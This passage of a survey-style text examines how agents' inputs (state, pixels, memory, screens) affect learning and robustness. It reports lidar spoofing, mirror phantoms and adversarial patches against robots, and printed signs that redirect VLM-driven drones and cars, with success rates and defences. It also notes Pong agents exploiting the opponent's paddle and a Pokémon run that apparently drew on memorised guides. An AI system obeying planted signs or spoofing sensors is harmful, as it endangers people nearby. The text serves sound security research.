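The humanoid's state consists of 54 numbers. An agent working from images received 63,504 numbers at a time, from three frames of 84 by 84 pixels with three colour values per pixel. It needed several frames because a single frame doesn't show movement, and a pole that looks upright may be falling either way.

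Camera placement explains some of the failures. The developers note that it was hard to position a camera to show both the fish's body and its target, and training cannot recover a target that isn't in the picture. The humanoid's images probably did contain enough information, because *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports a humanoid that learned to walk from images alone.

Better ways of learning from the same pixels then closed much of the gap. In *CURL*, Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) trained an agent to match two random crops of the same frames while it learned the task. Across six tasks, its scores averaged 846 after 500,000 steps, compared with 902 for an agent that received the state and 216 for one that learned from images without this method. After 100,000 steps, it averaged 560 and the agent that received the state averaged 774, so images still slowed early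 learning. These six tasks were also among the easier ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Latent Flow* (2021) notes that image-based methods of this period had caught up with learning from state on simple tasks, but still learned more slowly or reached lower scores on harder ones.

*Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) presented DrQ-v2, which shifts each training image by up to four pixels so that the agent doesn't depend on exact positions in the picture. It was the first method to solve the humanoid tasks from images without learning a model that predicts what will happen next. Training took about eight hours on one graphics processor for most tasks in the suite.

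In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the scores from images on 20 tasks after a million steps average 525 for CURL, 705 for DrQ-v2 and 786 for the paper's own method, Dreamer. (The published table gives higher "means" for DrQ-v2 and Dreamer, but it has swapped the labels for mean and median.)

By 2025, one algorithm could do well from either state or images. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the algorithm, MR.Q, on the same 28 tasks with each input. MR.Q had the highest overall score in both conditions, and only the part of the network that processes the input had to change.

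On the hardest tasks, agents that learn from images still do worse than agents that learn from state. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, redesigned the neural network that processes the images and matched or beat the leading methods on 29 tasks. But their agent didn't fully solve the seven hardest tasks in the control suite, and they write that closing the gap with state will take better algorithms as well as better networks.

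Results with a simulated hand show that the learning method can matter more than extra information. V-Simba solved or nearly solved three tasks, including opening a door, within a million frames. An earlier method, DrM, learned nothing useful in that time, even though it had the robot's internal state as an additional input.

All these agents learned each task from scratch. Many newer robot policies start from a model already trained on images and text, so the gap may be a different size for them.

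### Training with information the robot won't have

A developer can use exact state during training even if the finished robot will have only a camera. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) splits the learner into an actor, which chooses actions from images, and a critic, which estimates future reward using the simulator's full state. The actor learns to prefer actions the critic rates highly. After training, the developer can discard the critic, so the robot doesn't need exact state to act. The method improved performance and let more complex skills transfer to real robots.

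*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that the images in those tests showed nearly the whole workspace, with nothing hidden. The tests therefore showed that exact state helps a robot learn to interpret images, but not whether it helps when the images leave something out.

A critic that receives only the state can also misjudge a robot with memory. Suppose a key is in the left drawer. The robot's prospects are better if it saw somebody put the key there, but the state of the room is the same either way, so the critic gives both cases the same value. A critic that also receives the robot's past observations can give the two cases different values.

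The critic doesn't need the whole state either. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) shows that the critic can use any state-dependent signal without biasing what the actor learns, and proposes ways to measure which signals are useful.

Another approach trains a complete teacher first. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, used it for a car in CARLA, a driving simulator:

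1. A handwritten autopilot with access to the simulator's internal state drove for about four hours and produced about 157,000 frames.
2. The teacher received an overhead map of the surrounding lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, with the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It learned to predict the points the autopilot would drive through next. Shifting and rotating the map gave it practice in returning to the right lane.
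3. The student received the same speed and command, but one forward-facing camera image instead of the map. It learned to predict the teacher's points from the same recorded frames.
4. The student then drove in the simulator, and the teacher supplied the correct points for each situation the student got into. It did so for all four possible commands at once.
5. The finished student drove without the map or the teacher.

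The fourth step helps with the problem behind causal confusion, which is that recordings of an expert don't include the situations a learner gets into through its own mistakes. The teacher makes this step easy because it can supply an action for any situation, while a recording contains only what the autopilot did.

In simulation, the student completed every task in the original CARLA benchmark, which no earlier system had done. That benchmark doesn't count collisions or running red lights as failures. On a stricter simulated benchmark that counts serious collisions as failures, the student beat the previous best by 18 percentage points in dense traffic.

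### When the teacher relies on something hidden

Suppose a pedestrian is behind a parked van. The teacher brakes because the pedestrian is on its map, but the student's image shows only the van. In other training runs, the student gets the same image but there is no pedestrian, so the teacher keeps going. The student can therefore learn how often the teacher brakes when the image looks like this, but not when to brake.

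*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a simpler example. A student agent starts in the middle of a row of squares, with the goal at one end or the other, and can see only a short distance. It learns by copying a teacher that knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. In the middle of the row, half of the training examples are "left" and half are "right", so the student learns to choose at random.

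In a row that extends ten squares in each direction, an agent that sees one square ahead and remembers what it has seen does best to pick a direction, walk until the end is in view, and turn back if the goal isn't there. This takes 19 steps on average. The student instead wanders at random until it sees an end, which takes 9² = 81 steps on average, and then needs about 10 more to reach the goal, for a total of about 91. Its teacher never needs more than ten steps, but it never has to search, so it can't show the student how.

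One remedy is to make the teacher act in ways the student can copy. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) lowers the teacher's reward when its actions differ from what the student would do. *RAIL* (2026) goes further and lets the teacher act only on information that can be recovered from the student's observations. In its experiments, this reduced the gap between teacher and student, and the student learned faster than an agent trained directly on pixels. The restricted teacher may be worse at the task than one with full information, but that is a reasonable tradeoff if it slows down near parked vans that a teacher with the full map would drive past confidently.

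*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) also gives the student robot its past observations and a plan computed from the initial scene, which can help when its arm blocks the view. But the developer needs exact information about the scene to make that plan, so the robot still depends on information its sensors don't provide.

### Operating a physical environment through a screen

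In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) used an ordinary computer-use agent instead of training a separate robot policy. They built software that displays a physical environment on a screen, with buttons and keyboard shortcuts for acting in it. The agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. They entered it in four competitions at workshops of ECCV 2026, a computer-vision conference, and changed only the interface software from one competition to the next.

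They also compared the screen with direct API commands on a subset of validation tasks, using the same model and available operations. Each row of the table has its own measure, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Competition | Task | Place | API score | Screen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Mark the part of a 3D scan to use, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the objects in a video that fit a description | 2nd | 95.8 | 94.6 |
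| DialNav | Find a place by asking a guide for directions | 3rd | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| VLNVerse | Follow written directions through a building | 6th | 83.9 | 85.2 |

Scores with the two interfaces were within four points of each other on every task, and were higher with the screen on two. The published comparison gives no margins of error, so even the four-point gap may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that having to find and click the controls no longer hurts a capable agent's performance much, although it did in some older desktop experiments.

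The agent had a lot of help from the software. When it clicked on an object, specialised models traced the object's outline. The agent worked with simulated buildings, panoramas, scans and videos, and never had to move a real machine.

Aggarwal and Welleck argue that robotics will end up with general models, as computer use did. They trained a general vision-language model to write commands for two simulated robot arms as plain text. It succeeded in 56% of 1,000 new attempts, against 59% for π0.5, a specialised robot model trained on the same demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance. They acknowledge that a humanoid, with many more motors, would need a more compact way to write its actions.

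A robot that observes both a camera view and a software control panel can be deceived by a misleading sign in its surroundings or by misleading text in the panel. In DialNav, for example, the agent reads its directions in a message window.

### False lidar returns

If a lidar pulse returns after 33 nanoseconds, the object is about 5 metres away, because light travels about 10 metres in that time, to the object and back. An attacker who fires another laser at the sensor at the right moment can make it record a point where there is no object. A bystander is unlikely to notice, because automotive lidar normally uses infrared light, which people can't see.

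A few false lidar points may not be enough to make a car's software detect an obstacle. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that replaying false points without further planning never made the driving system Baidu Apollo detect one. A real car covered a wider angle and produced many more points than the attack did. The researchers recorded the false returns indoors and added them to the software's input, so they didn't test the attack on a moving car.

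The same researchers did better when they used knowledge of the detection model to arrange the points. This created a false obstacle 5 metres ahead in 75% of attempts, according to the review *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that attackers didn't need that knowledge if they could add 60 or more points. With that many points, all three types of lidar-only detector consistently reported an obstacle 5 to 8 metres ahead.

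An attacker can also hide a real obstacle from lidar. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), one attack sends false echoes that appear to come from so close to the sensor that the software discards them. With a moving vehicle, it removed 90% of an obstacle's points in 92.7% of attempts. The survey also repeats a criticism that much earlier lidar research tested only one sensor model and assumed attackers had abilities that nobody had confirmed. These rates may therefore not hold for other sensors.

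Mirrors can have similar effects without a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used reflective surfaces to create phantom obstacles and to hide real ones. It tested the optics in controlled real-world experiments and used the CARLA simulator to study the attacks safely in traffic. A passer-by could see the mirror but would have no reason to connect it with a car braking for an obstacle that isn't there.

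### Patches that mislead robot arms

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as to put a slice of bread in a basket, into robot movements. Attackers can mislead it with a printed patch, much as altered product pictures misled web agents. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) reports tests in which early patches raised average failure rates to as much as 100%.

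Attack success rates need a baseline, because robots often fail without any attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports 100% success for a patch designed with full access to the model. The rate by the same measure was 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with an unoptimised patch, so optimising the pattern accounts for about 60 of the 100 percentage points. The patch looks like an ordinary picture, so a person could see it without suspecting anything.

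The same paper demonstrates the attack on a real Franka robot arm. When the researchers put the printed patch in the camera's view, the arm made the movement they had chosen and then stayed still. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This shows that the attack can work outside a simulator, but it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds there.

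*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports success rates from physical trials, with 50 trials per condition. A patch cut a robot's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. The attackers could design the patch from just the start of each task, but they needed some information from inside the model.

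These drops count as successful attacks only if the attacker wants to stop the robot from doing its job. Making it put the bottle in a particular place would be harder.

Keeping a model secret may not protect a robot much. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a single patch, attached to the object the robot has to handle, that disrupted several kinds of task. In tests on five robot policies, it also worked against models the attackers hadn't used to design it.

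### Signs that a robot obeys

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether readable signs could redirect drones and cars controlled by vision-language models. The attacker couldn't touch the vehicle or inspect the model, but knew its task and standing instructions. The table shows how often, in percent, the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. In the first three tests, the researchers digitally added signs to images they hadn't used to design those signs. In the last two, they used printed signs and photographs from a small robot car's camera.

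| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Drone looks for a police car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Car chooses a manoeuvre | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

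The robot-car tests scored the model's command for each photograph, such as "stop" or "proceed". They show that a sign still works after printing, in poor light and from different angles, but they didn't measure collisions. In a separate test, a simulated drone flew the whole landing. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but a sign on the cluttered roof diverted it there in 92% of runs.

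These models are older, and current ones may resist better. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), which tests planted instructions in a simulated home, also calls for caution. The simulator doesn't model fire, injury or damage, so the paper measures only whether robots attempt the planted actions.

GPT-4o's explanations suggest that the signs changed its decisions without hiding anything from it. In one case, the model described the vehicle in front and warned that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the car to proceed because of the sign.

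The signs work only on a robot that can read. A conventional detector, trained to find cars and pedestrians, can't follow written instructions. In the first three tests, signs raised the rate of wrong answers by 71 to 91 percentage points for GPT-4o, compared with 18 to 52 for InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to better text recognition. GPT-4o made fewer errors when there was no sign, so the more capable model was more vulnerable to the signs. Two models that differ in many other ways aren't enough to establish a general rule.

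Robots also need to be able to read. A delivery robot has to find house numbers, and a car has to obey a temporary sign at roadworks. Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering text out of the image or training the model to disregard it, but a robot that ignored all text would lose these abilities. Deceptive signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, and a bystander who doesn't know the language may not realise that anything is wrong.

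Privileged training might help a robot handle misleading signs. A teacher that acts on a simulator's exact state is unaffected by signs in the image, so it could show a student the right action in scenes with misleading ones. The student would still have to learn which signs to obey, and the simulator would have to include deceptions like those the student will meet.

### How far a second sensor helps

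A camera can expose a false lidar return by showing an empty road where the lidar reports a car, but the robot needs a rule for what to do when the two disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it will still brake for a car hidden from the lidar alone, but a false return can also make it stop. If it brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it will ignore the false return but may hit a real car that an attacker has hidden from one of them. Braking for either sensor is usually safer, though a sudden stop on a motorway is also dangerous.

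An attacker may also be able to make the sensors appear to agree. A camera measures an object's direction much better than its distance. Suppose a real car is 40 metres ahead, and the attacker adds false lidar points 10 metres ahead in the same direction. The camera shows a car in that direction, which seems to confirm the false points. The software could catch this by checking the car's apparent size, since at 10 metres it would look four times as wide.

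Lidar can help against signs that deceive a robot about shape or position. It could detect the vehicle in front of the robot car or clutter on the roof, but the drone couldn't use it to identify which of two cars belongs to the police.

The lidar's usefulness also depends on what receives its measurements. GPT-4o had already detected the obstacle when it directed the car to proceed, so it might also fail to act on a distance reading. A separate program that stops the car whenever something is too close would work regardless of the model's output. That program wouldn't help an arm that a patch has stopped, or a delivery robot that a sign has sent down a clear road to the wrong address.

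## Games: memory, board state or screen

A game program keeps an exact record of the game's state and draws the screen from it, so researchers can have agents play the same game from either the record or the screen. They can also repeat a game thousands of times and score it exactly. This should make games the cleanest test of how observations affect performance, though in practice other differences between agents often obscure the comparison.

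### Atari from memory and from the screen

The Atari 2600, a console from 1977, has 128 bytes of working memory. Those bytes hold nearly everything about the game at a given moment, apart from the fixed rules and graphics on the cartridge. An agent that knew the cartridge's program could roughly work out the screen from those bytes. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal agent should do at least about as well from memory as from the screen.

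*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) showed that a neural network could learn Atari games from raw pixels. In *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016), Sygnowski and Michalewski kept the learning method but gave the network the console's 128 bytes of memory, either instead of the screen or together with it. The table shows each agent's best score.

| Input | Breakout | Seaquest | Bowling |
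|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 213 | 1,808 | 54 |
| Memory, small network | 100 | 1,360 | 58 |
| Memory, larger network | 178 | 2,680 | 66 |
| Both, simple combination | 144 | 489 | not reported |
| Both, larger network | 68 | 1,700 | not reported |

The larger memory network did better than the screen agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, but worse in Breakout. All the agents played Bowling badly. These are the best results from training runs whose scores fluctuated widely. When Sygnowski and Michalewski retested the Breakout networks, all of them scored about 30% lower.

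Changing how long the agents repeated each action, a setting unrelated to the input, had an effect just as large. They normally repeated each action for four frames. Repeating it for eight raised the small memory network's Seaquest score from 1,360 to 2,064, which is above the screen agent's. The table therefore shows that agents can learn from both inputs, but not which input is better.

Giving agents both the memory and the screen didn't help, although an ideal agent could have ignored one of them. A network designed for images is built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. But neighbouring bytes of memory may be unrelated (one might store a score and the next a position), so the network has to learn what each byte means. In Seaquest the player must surface before the oxygen runs out, but the memory agents never learned to use the oxygen counter.

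A single screen frame can also leave out objects that are in the game, because some Atari games draw certain objects only every few frames to get around hardware limits. In Space Invaders, the enemy's shots can appear on every second frame, and an agent that receives only the frames in between can't tell a safe position from a deadly one. Screen agents avoid this kind of aliasing by using several frames together, while the memory agents needed only the memory from the last frame.

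### Object lists and the wrong paddle

*OCAtari* (2023) presents software that turns Atari games into lists of objects, each with a category and a position. It can extract the objects from the picture or from the console's memory. The picture method makes a new list for every frame, so it doesn't by itself track objects from one frame to the next. The software can also leave out the score and other status displays, which an agent should in principle learn to ignore.

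Object lists make it easier to check what an agent is responding to. In Pong, for example, researchers found that trained agents followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The agents scored well because the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, which makes the paddle's height nearly as good a guide as the ball's. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agents played badly, even though the ball was still visible.

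This resembles the driving network that learned to brake when the brake light was on, except that these agents had practised the game rather than just copying recordings. Removing the opponent's paddle from the list before training would force an agent to use the ball. But the paddle's position is also useful, since a good player aims away from it.

### Numbers for Dota, a camera for StarCraft

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019, received thousands of numbers several times a second through an interface for scripted bots instead of playing from the screen. The numbers included the position and health of every unit its team could see. A human player has to move a camera around the map and click on units to get some of this information. OpenAI argued that the numbers approximated what a person could find out. Critics replied that finding it out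 is part of the game, and that a program given exact distances never misjudges whether a spell will reach.

DeepMind's AlphaStar raised the same dispute in StarCraft II, and DeepMind built versions with two different interfaces. The version that won all ten of its matches against two professionals in December 2018 observed the whole map at once, except for areas hidden from its own units. The other version had to move a camera and observed only part of the map in detail. It lost its one public match, in January 2019, to a player the first version had beaten 5–0.

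One match is very little evidence of how the camera view affected AlphaStar's play, and DeepMind had trained the camera version for only a week. In DeepMind's internal matches, the camera and whole-map versions were nearly equal in strength. Much of the argument was about AlphaStar's actions rather than what it could see. It issued fewer commands per minute than the professionals on average, but in a battle it could issue bursts of precise commands that no person could match. Later in 2019, with a camera and a tighter limit on its actions, it ranked above 99.8% of active human players, so it evidently didn't need to see the whole map to play well.

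### Pokémon with and without the game's memory

The same choice arose when language models played Pokémon, a series of role-playing games in which reaction time hardly matters. In 2025, harnesses typically read the player's position and other data from the game's memory and gave them to the model as text. *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, describes the models' vision of the game as very bad, which was a good reason to use text. Its author considered adding a second copy of Claude that would have a map of the explored area and only give directions.

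Later models managed without this help. Anthropic's video *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision* shows a complete run from screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also finished the game with vision alone.

Better eyesight may not explain the difference, because FireRed came out in 2004 and the internet is full of guides to it. The blogger qingze repeated the experiment in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* and found that the model's reasoning mentioned things that weren't on the screen. In an example from qingze's follow-up, *The Brave Wanderer*, Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game showed it. By qingze's estimate, half of the model's fluency came from memorised walkthroughs. In the formal model's terms, the policy π already contained much of the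 state that the screenshots left out.

A newer game better tests whether a model can play from the screen. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol completing a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. The model couldn't have memorised that challenge, though its training data may have included material about the first game in the series.

These runs differed in model and harness as well as input. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* notes that even Claude's harness changed fairly often. One change let the player run away from random battles in fewer steps, which saved space in the model's context. A full game is too long and expensive to repeat many times under each condition, so the Pokémon runs show what models can do from pixels but not how much the memory data helped.

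### ARC-AGI-3

Two models scored much higher on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup than with the standard one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. People play these games as coloured pictures, while models have received them as text, so a better view of the board could explain the gap, but the scores alone don't establish that.

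But the adapted setup, unlike the standard one, keeps the model's reasoning between moves, as it did in the earlier comparison with GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness already supplies all the information needed to solve each game. The gap therefore shouldn't count as evidence about text and pictures.

A model needs much less reasoning when it can remember its conclusions about a game than when it has to work the game out again on every turn. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort to 17.5% at low effort. On the adapted harness, which let it keep its earlier conclusions, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, including "none".

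The form of the observation can still matter indirectly, because it affects how much memory the observation takes up. Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which takes at least 4,096 characters to write out. In the comparison OpenAI ran with GPT-5.6 Sol, the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. That limit leaves room for at most 42 frames, while a person takes about 50 moves to complete one level of a public game. A shorter description of each frame would have let the model keep more of its history. Faisal mentions a prize-winning method by Alexis Fox and co-authors that keeps the complete history outside the conversation and lets the model search it with code.

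#### Does the format of the frame matter?

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, argues that perception of the frame isn't what limits leading models. Its evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game with no special harness and 97.1% with a harness researchers had built by hand. This shows that the model could play from that interface once it had the right strategy. But the harness may also have reorganised what the model read, so the format could still affect performance. On another game, the model scored 0% with the same harness.

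In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in different forms. When the frame was a grid of numbers, the model used up 200 to 300 actions without finishing. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and 12 with a picture and a description of the layout. When it could also write search programs, it needed 6 actions, compared with about 10 for a person.

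Differences like these would have a large effect on the score. The agent's score for a level is roughly (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a person needs and a is the number the agent needs. If a person needs 10 actions, an agent that takes 12 scores 69%, and one that takes 24 scores 17%. But Banwait tested one model on one level in a single trial, so the result is largely anecdotal.

The larger runs in the same paper suggest a much smaller effect. Banwait built an agent called Sarbloh, in which an ordinary program analyses each frame and gives the model a short briefing on the objects in it and how they relate. On the public games, Sarbloh scored 59.4% without the briefing and 63.5% with it. A four-point gain, from one run each, is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that perception, not planning, decides success.

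The briefing separates what the program can calculate, such as whether a wall encloses an object, from what it has to guess, such as whether the object is the player, a goal or a decoration. It marks each guess about an object's role as a guess and suggests a single action that would test it. On 23 games that Banwait hadn't used to develop the program, the program reproduced every cell of the grid correctly, but its guesses about roles were right only 6% to 50% of the time. A harness that presented such guesses as facts would mislead its agent even without an attacker.

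Capable models can also build their own descriptions of this kind. GPT-6 Astra's notes reduce a frame to a few symbols, such as the player's coordinates, direction and carried items. On the adapted harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. If Astra received its frames as text, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, the strongest models no longer need the picture for these games. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) gives its agent every frame as both text and an image but doesn't compare the two, so the size of the effect for current models remains unknown.

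### An opponent that wins by falling over

The studies of these games tested how much an extra input helps an agent. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) measured both how much an input helps an agent and how much it makes the agent vulnerable. The paper used simulated robots that compete in pairs. In the game You Shall Not Pass, two humanoids start face to face. The runner wins by reaching the finish line; otherwise the blocker wins. Each robot observes the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints.

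The victims were existing agents that had learned by playing against copies of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues kept each victim fixed and trained a new opponent, called the adversary, against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The adversary learned only from the games and had no access to the victim's network. It could change what the victim observed only by moving its own body.

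In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary fell to the ground and lay in a contorted position instead of learning to block. The runner could have gone past it, but lost its balance and fell without being touched. The adversary beat this runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

The adversary had found particular positions that made the runner's network produce bad movements. Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain its success, because an opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1% of games against the same runner. The adversary also caused activity inside the network unlike anything that normal opponents caused.

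To check that the runner's view of the adversary was responsible, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the runner's observation with a fixed, typical starting position and changed nothing else. The table shows the percentage of games the runner won, out of 1,000 in each case.

| Runner's observation | Normal blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the opponent's position | 53 | 14 |
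| Opponent's position hidden | 22 | 99 |

Hiding the opponent's position from the runner made it do 31 points worse against a normal blocker, whose location it needs to know, but 85 points better against the adversary. The runner's network, its actions and both opponents stayed the same, so this one input must account for both effects.

Which runner wins more often depends on the share of its opponents that are adversaries. If that share is r, the runner that sees its opponent wins 0.53 − 0.39r of its games, and the one that doesn't wins 0.22 + 0.77r. The two rates are equal when r is about 0.27, so hiding the opponent helps only if more than about a quarter of opponents are adversaries. That share is high for most settings, but not for those where attackers can choose their targets.

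An ideal agent wouldn't face this choice. It would use its opponent's exact position against a normal blocker, but ignore it and run past when the opponent was lying on the ground. It could then win about 53% of games against the normal blocker and 99% against the opponent on the ground. The real runner breaks one of Blackwell's premises because it doesn't make the best use of what it observes, and training the adversary amounts to searching for the observations the runner uses worst.

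The 22% and the 99% might not hold if the agents were trained differently. The runner had learned with its opponent in view, so a runner trained without that input from the start might do better than 22% against a normal blocker. The adversary had trained against the runner that could see. An adversary trained against the masked runner couldn't confuse it by lying in odd positions, but might learn to get in its way.

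Gleave and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained the runner instead. Training against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to handle a normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly fixed that, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first had. They won by lying down where the runner would trip over them, so the retraining may have stopped the confusing positions from working and left only physical obstruction.

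The attack also worked less well in some other games. In a sumo contest between humanoids, where a robot that falls loses at once, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. Adversaries won far less often in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling only 15 values in the victim's observation, instead of 24. That fits the idea that larger observations make an agent easier to attack. But a four-legged robot is also harder to knock off balance, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

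### Exact observation in Go

The runner might have fallen over because a stream of joint positions is hard to interpret. Observations in the board game Go are much clearer. A program receives the exact position of every stone, neither side has hidden information, and an attacker can only make legal moves. If deception always depended on unclear or incomplete observations, a superhuman Go program should be safe from it.

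*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) shows that a program can be deceived even when it observes the whole board. Its attack beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97% of games at superhuman settings, although the attacking program isn't a strong player. It leads KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the group as safe until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

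Examining more possible continuations before each move didn't remove KataGo's weakness. The attack could still beat the program at 10 million visits (continuations examined) per move.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a version from May 2024, after several rounds of this training. The researchers trained an older attacking program further against the new version. The attacker then won 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move, again by capturing a ring, but a larger and more oblong one. The original attack had won far more often against the undefended program, so the defence had an effect. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network, but newly trained attackers beat both.

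These attacks reach KataGo by the definition used for web pages, because every stone the attacker places changes what the program observes. But the observation is accurate and complete. KataGo has all the information it needs to see that the ring is in danger, and it still misjudges the position. Hiding the attacker's stones, as Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker, would make the game unplayable. The remaining defences are better training or a separate check on how the program judges large groups. By 2024, the published defences had made the attack harder but had not stopped it.
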